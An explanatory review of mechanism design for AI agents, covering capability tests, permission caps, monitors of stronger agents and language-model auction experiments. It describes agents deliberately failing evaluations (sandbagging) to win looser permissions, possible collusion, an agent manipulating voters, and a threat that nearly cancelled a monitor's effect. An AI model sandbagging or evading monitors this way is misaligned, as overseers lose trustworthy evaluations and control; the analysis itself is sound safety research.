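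A large fine didn't guarantee compliance either. In another condition, the prompt described the rule as optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. GPT-OSS-120B still chose a certified supplier in every trial, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18%.

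## Mechanisms proved for AI agents, and how language models behave in them

The designer can derive an audit rate only if it knows what an agent gains by breaking the rule, and the purchasing assistants' responses to fines suggest that the designer often won't know this. Bergemann and colleagues prove results for a designer that knows neither an agent's preferences nor what the agent can do.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

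In this model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, its beliefs, the actions it can carry out and what it can find out about the world. The designer commits to a rule that turns the agent's report of its type into a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity prohibits an action, so the same mathematics covers rewards in training and permissions in deployment. The agent reports its type, may then learn more about the task, and then acts.

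A report can be any behaviour that the designer sees before deployment, such as a test score or the record from a trial period. An agent can understate its ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't overstate its ability by passing a test that is beyond it. Sandbagging needn't involve any understanding, because if developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that survives is the kind they don't notice.

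The central theorem is a revelation principle. If a designer can achieve an outcome with any mechanism, it can also achieve it by asking the agent for its type and recommending an action, with rewards that make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice. To do this, the designer works out what each type would do in the original mechanism, asks the agent for its type, and recommends what that type would have done. The agent gains nothing by lying, because an agent that can pass for another type could already have copied that type's behaviour in the original mechanism. The designer can therefore limit its search to mechanisms of this form.

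Rewarding honest reports isn't enough, because the agent acts after it reports. It might pretend to be weak, receive loose permissions and then use the abilities it hid, so the rewards must also deter that combination. The theorem guarantees only that honest and obedient play is one equilibrium. There may be others, including some in which agents collude, and Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling them out to later work.

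### One limit or several

In their main example, an agent chooses a number, such as how many units of computing power to rent. The amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only the agent sees it. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount rented and the amount needed. The agent would like to rent b units more than needed, where b is its bias. The designer can cap the amount it rents.

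Raising the cap slightly helps when the need is above the cap, but does harm when the need is below it by less than b, because then only the cap restrains the agent. The two effects balance at a cap of 10 − b, so a more biased agent should get a tighter cap.

Now suppose the designer faces one of two equally likely agents. One can manage at most 8 units and the other can manage 10. A test can show whether an agent manages 10.

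| | Cap for the less able agent | Cap for the more able agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More able agent is less biased (1 against 4)** | | | |
| Designer knows which agent it faces | 6 | 9 | 4.17 |
| Cap depends on the test | 6 | 9 | 4.17 |
| One cap for both | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.68 |
| **More able agent is more biased (4 against 1)** | | | |
| Designer knows which agent it faces | 8 | 6 | 4.23 |
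| Cap depends on the test, and the able agent fails it on purpose | 8 | 8 | 4.90 |
| One cap for both | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.68 |

In the first case, the designer does as well with the test as with full knowledge. The able agent passes and gets the looser cap, which the other agent wants but can't qualify for. In the second case, the designer wants to hold the able agent to 6, but that agent can deliberately fail the test and get 8, so the designer does best to ignore the test and set a single cap. Bergemann and colleagues proved both results for a continuous range of abilities. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the best rule gives a range of them the same cap and gives the most able agents a looser one.

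The result is relevant to how AI companies decide which models to release. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that set stricter deployment requirements for models evaluated as more capable. If a lower score on these evaluations brings more access, a capable model has an incentive to underperform.

The designer has to know how bias changes with ability, even though it doesn't know the agent's type, and for AI systems this relationship is an open empirical question. If the designer set caps of 6 and 9 and the more able agent were more biased, the average loss would be 6.42. A single cap gives an average loss of 4.68 either way. In this example, caps of 6 and 9 are better than a single cap only if the designer is at least 77% sure that the more able agent is less biased. If it is only 60% sure, it should still use the test but set the caps closer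 together, at about 6.8 and 7.4.

### Rewards that depend on another agent

With two agents, the designer can base each agent's reward on what the other does. Suppose both see how much computing power is needed and each rents its own. One wants to rent too much and the other too little by the same amount, but the designer doesn't know the amount or which agent is which. It fines each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their choices. If one wants 1 unit too much and the other 1 unit too little, they rent 0.1 units too much and 0.1 units too little. A heavier fine brings both closer to the right amount.

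Biases of unequal size need a more complicated reward. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the two biases lie on a known falling curve, so that each bias of one agent corresponds to exactly one opposite bias of the other. They construct rewards under which the difference between the two actions reveals both biases and cancels them. The designer can make the loss as small as they like.

This works only if the designer has the right curve. If the biases are actually 1 and −0.5, the simple fine above leaves both agents renting too much, by about 0.33 and 0.18 units. If both biases are 1, the agents agree with each other, pay no fine and each rent a full unit too much. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may well share a bias in this way, so a designer would need agents with reliably different biases. How to couple rewards when the biases don't lie on a known curve remains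 an open problem.

Another scheme rewards each agent according to how well the beliefs that go with its reported type predict the other agents' reports. With large enough rewards, this can produce any outcome the agents can carry out. The scheme works only if the designer knows what every type believes about the other agents and no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark.

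Their design for a weak AI monitor that oversees a stronger agent needs less information. The monitor can observe the agent's bias but not the right action, and may be biased itself. It reports the agent's bias, and the designer sets the agent's rewards to cancel the reported bias. To deter false reports, the designer also permits two extreme actions, with rewards that lead the agent to choose one if the report is wrong. The monitor would lose more from either extreme than it could gain by lying. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If that limit is 1 in the rental example, the high extreme must be above about 15.6 units.

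This design's weakness is that an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor underestimates the agent's bias by 0.5, the agent rents more than 15.6 units in one case in twenty, although nobody ever needs more than 10.

### Permissions that depend on past behaviour

These mechanisms run once, but Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may want to revise a mechanism after seeing how the agent behaves, and they call for a dynamic theory. Tian develops one in which the agent's aims and abilities can change and the designer may not observe its actions. The designer commits in advance to a rule that makes permissions depend on past behaviour.

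Suppose misusing a tool would gain an agent 3 today, while keeping access to it is worth 1 in every later period. If the designer always detects misuse and permanently withdraws the tool, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would lose future access worth 9, which exceeds the gain of 3, so it does not misuse the tool. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would lose only 1, so it does. Patience therefore makes the agent easier to govern here, whereas it helped bidders drive down a seller's prices. If the designer detects misuse only a fifth of the time, the patient agent's expected loss falls to 1.8, and avoiding misuse is no longer its best plan.

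Tian extends the revelation principle to this setting and separates three losses in governing the agent. The designer gives something up to learn the agent's private information, may give up more because tests can't stop able agents from posing as weaker ones, and faces further limits when it can't see what the agent does. In a worked case, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks by a constant factor each period. If the factor is 0.8, about a third remains after five periods. This supports starting an agent under tight control and loosening that control gradually. But the distortion caused by hidden actions doesn't necessarily fade, so the best level of control may not fall steadily.

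Permissions can change as often under Tian's rule as under any tuning rule, but the designer has already worked out how the agent would best respond to the entire rule, including by sacrificing something now to get better permissions later. The designer has then chosen a rule under which the agent does best by being honest and obedient. A seller that resets its reserve price after each auction to suit past bids has done no such calculation, so a patient bidder can steer the price in ways the seller didn't foresee. To do the calculation, Tian's designer must know how the agent's type is likely to change, how accurate the monitoring is and how much the agent values the future.

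A rule fixed in advance can still depend on something the agent can influence. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people affected by an AI agent vote each period on whether to renew its computing budget. Supporters and objectors make separate contributions, and each side's weight is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who pay 4 each have a weight of 100, while one objector who pays 36 has a weight of 36. The agent keeps its budget as long as its supporters lead by a set margin, and needs a larger margin to restart after a halt. The formula limits the influence of wealth but doesn't prevent the agent from manipulating the voters, which Chandra and colleagues call the central open problem.

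The blog Knowledge Problem criticizes the model by Bergemann and colleagues more broadly, arguing that a mechanism based on the designer's fixed beliefs can't correct itself, and that somebody needs the authority to change the rules when circumstances change. Its alternative is an electricity market in which household devices bid every few minutes, so that the price rises and demand falls whenever the local grid is near its limit. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%.

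The trial is good evidence that price feedback can keep a system within a physical limit. It is weaker evidence about strategic agents, because the devices followed bidding formulas and a single household probably had little influence on the price. Tian's rule already responds to behaviour, which addresses part of the criticism. But the rule doesn't specify who may replace it if the underlying model proves wrong, and allowing replacement would weaken the commitment that the theorems depend on.

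### Language models in standard auctions

The theorems assume that an agent finds and plays its best strategy. Auctions are a convenient way to test this assumption because theory gives the exact best bid. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in seven auction settings. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against one another, instructed to maximise expected profit.

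The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments. With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, as an oil field might be, but each bidder has only a rough estimate. The highest estimate is usually too high, so a winner who ignores this tends to overpay.

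| | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

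GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly as the theory prescribes in private-value auctions, where it knew its own value. It was much less accurate in common-value auctions, where it had to allow for what winning would reveal about its estimate. The percentage errors in the two settings use different benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a common-value error of 15 to 30% is still large.

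Most of the models that missed the best bid in second-price auctions bid too low, whereas people usually bid too high. A designer who corrected for human overbidding would therefore make these models' error worse.

### Making the best choice easier to see

A second-price auction can also run as an ascending clock. The price rises in small steps, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. The best strategy is still to bid up to one's true value, but it is easier to recognise. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying in for another step can't lead to a loss, and leaving guarantees a gain of zero. With a sealed bid, the bidder has to compare outcomes for every combination of rival bids to see that bidding their true value is best.

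*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two formats with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. Again, all the bidders in an auction ran on the same model.

| Average bid minus value | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

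The clock didn't reveal when rivals dropped out, so the improvement can't have come from watching them. Shah and colleagues also found smaller errors with a clock wherever they had enough bids to judge. They had no bids from GPT-5-mini because it never completed the step-by-step procedure, although it stated the best strategy outright.

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text. The models' short written plans suggested what was going wrong. The most common was to bid just below value to leave a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. The table gives the average distance between bid and value across the four models. The first column differs slightly between rows because some changes had their own comparison groups.

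| Change to the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks the bidder to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Restates the rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks the bidder to predict its rivals' bids | $3.16 | $3.93 |
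| Tells the bidder that it is averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two changes that improved the bids explained a fact about the rules. The improvements are statistically significant when tested alone, but fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level after correcting for all twenty changes the researchers tried. Asking for more reasoning about rivals made the bids worse. The changes in the third and fourth rows had no detectable effect on bids.

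Changes in the model's bids did not match changes in its written plans. After the model read that its bid decides only whether it wins, its bids improved, but none of its 600 plans repeated the point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% without improving the bids. A designer who wants to know whether an agent understands a mechanism should therefore look at what it does as well as what it writes.

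### If the agent misses its best strategy

Even in an incentive-compatible mechanism, the outcome depends on whether agents report truthfully. Suppose three bidders value an item at $40, $30 and $20. If they all bid $5 too low, the right bidder still wins, but the seller gets $25 instead of $30. If only the first bidder underbids, at $28, the item goes to someone who values it $10 less. Some of the models in the sealed auctions missed by $10 to $20, so mistakes of this size are realistic.

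The mechanisms of Bergemann and colleagues differ in how much harm a mistake can do. If the designer can enforce a cap, it holds even when the agent is confused. If an able agent with a bias of 1 fails the test by accident, it gets a cap of 6 instead of 9. The designer's loss from that agent rises from 0.87 to 2.67, but the agent gains no dangerous permission.

Coupled rewards are more fragile because each agent's best choice depends on the mistakes it expects from its partner. With the fine of 4.5 times the squared difference, an agent that expects its partner to rent one unit more by mistake does best to rent 0.82 units more itself. If the fine were eleven times as heavy, it would do best to rent 0.98 units more. The heavier fine brings competent agents closer to the right amount, but it also makes each agent follow the other's mistakes more closely.

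Newer models make many of these mistakes less often. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed the best sealed bid by an average of $0.03 under the standard wording. But when the researchers restated the rule as a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5, which had always bid its true value, missed by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction with three bidders, which is to bid two thirds of one's value, but then applied it to a second-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

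All of these models now have stronger successors, and simple private-value auctions may soon be too easy to reveal much. Common-value auctions and unfamiliar wording are harder tests. A designer should still test a mechanism on the actual agents with the exact text they will read, since rewording one paragraph was enough to make the model stop following a strategy it otherwise played perfectly. More skilled agents will also be better at finding profitable lies where a mechanism allows them, including convincing ways to deliberately fail a test.

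### Whether a language model has preferences

A more basic objection is that a language model may not have the stable preferences a mechanism relies on. In auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to be risk-seeking raised its average bid from $0.50 below its value for the item to $8.40 above. Attitudes to risk can't justify this change, because anyone who prefers more money to less does best in this auction by bidding their value.

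Bergemann and colleagues offer three replies. First, training rewards some actions over others, so a language model's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. Second, preferences are just a compact description of consistent choices and need not correspond to anything inside the language model. They cite studies in which GPT models passed standard tests of consistency and larger models made more consistent choices. Third, they expect market competition to favour systems with coherent preferences, since others can exploit inconsistent ones. The designer doesn't need to know these preferences, because the economic model already treats them as uncertain.

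They acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, and suggest reading their results as specific to a given prompt. This is reasonable when the designer writes the prompt, but less so for a marketplace or regulator that governs other people's agents, because an owner can have an agent tested under one prompt and then run it under another. In the simulated metals market, a threat from the sellers' chief executive nearly eliminated the effect of the platform's monitor. To rely on a test, the designer would have to fix the prompt as well as the permissions, or repeat the test whenever the owner changes the prompt.
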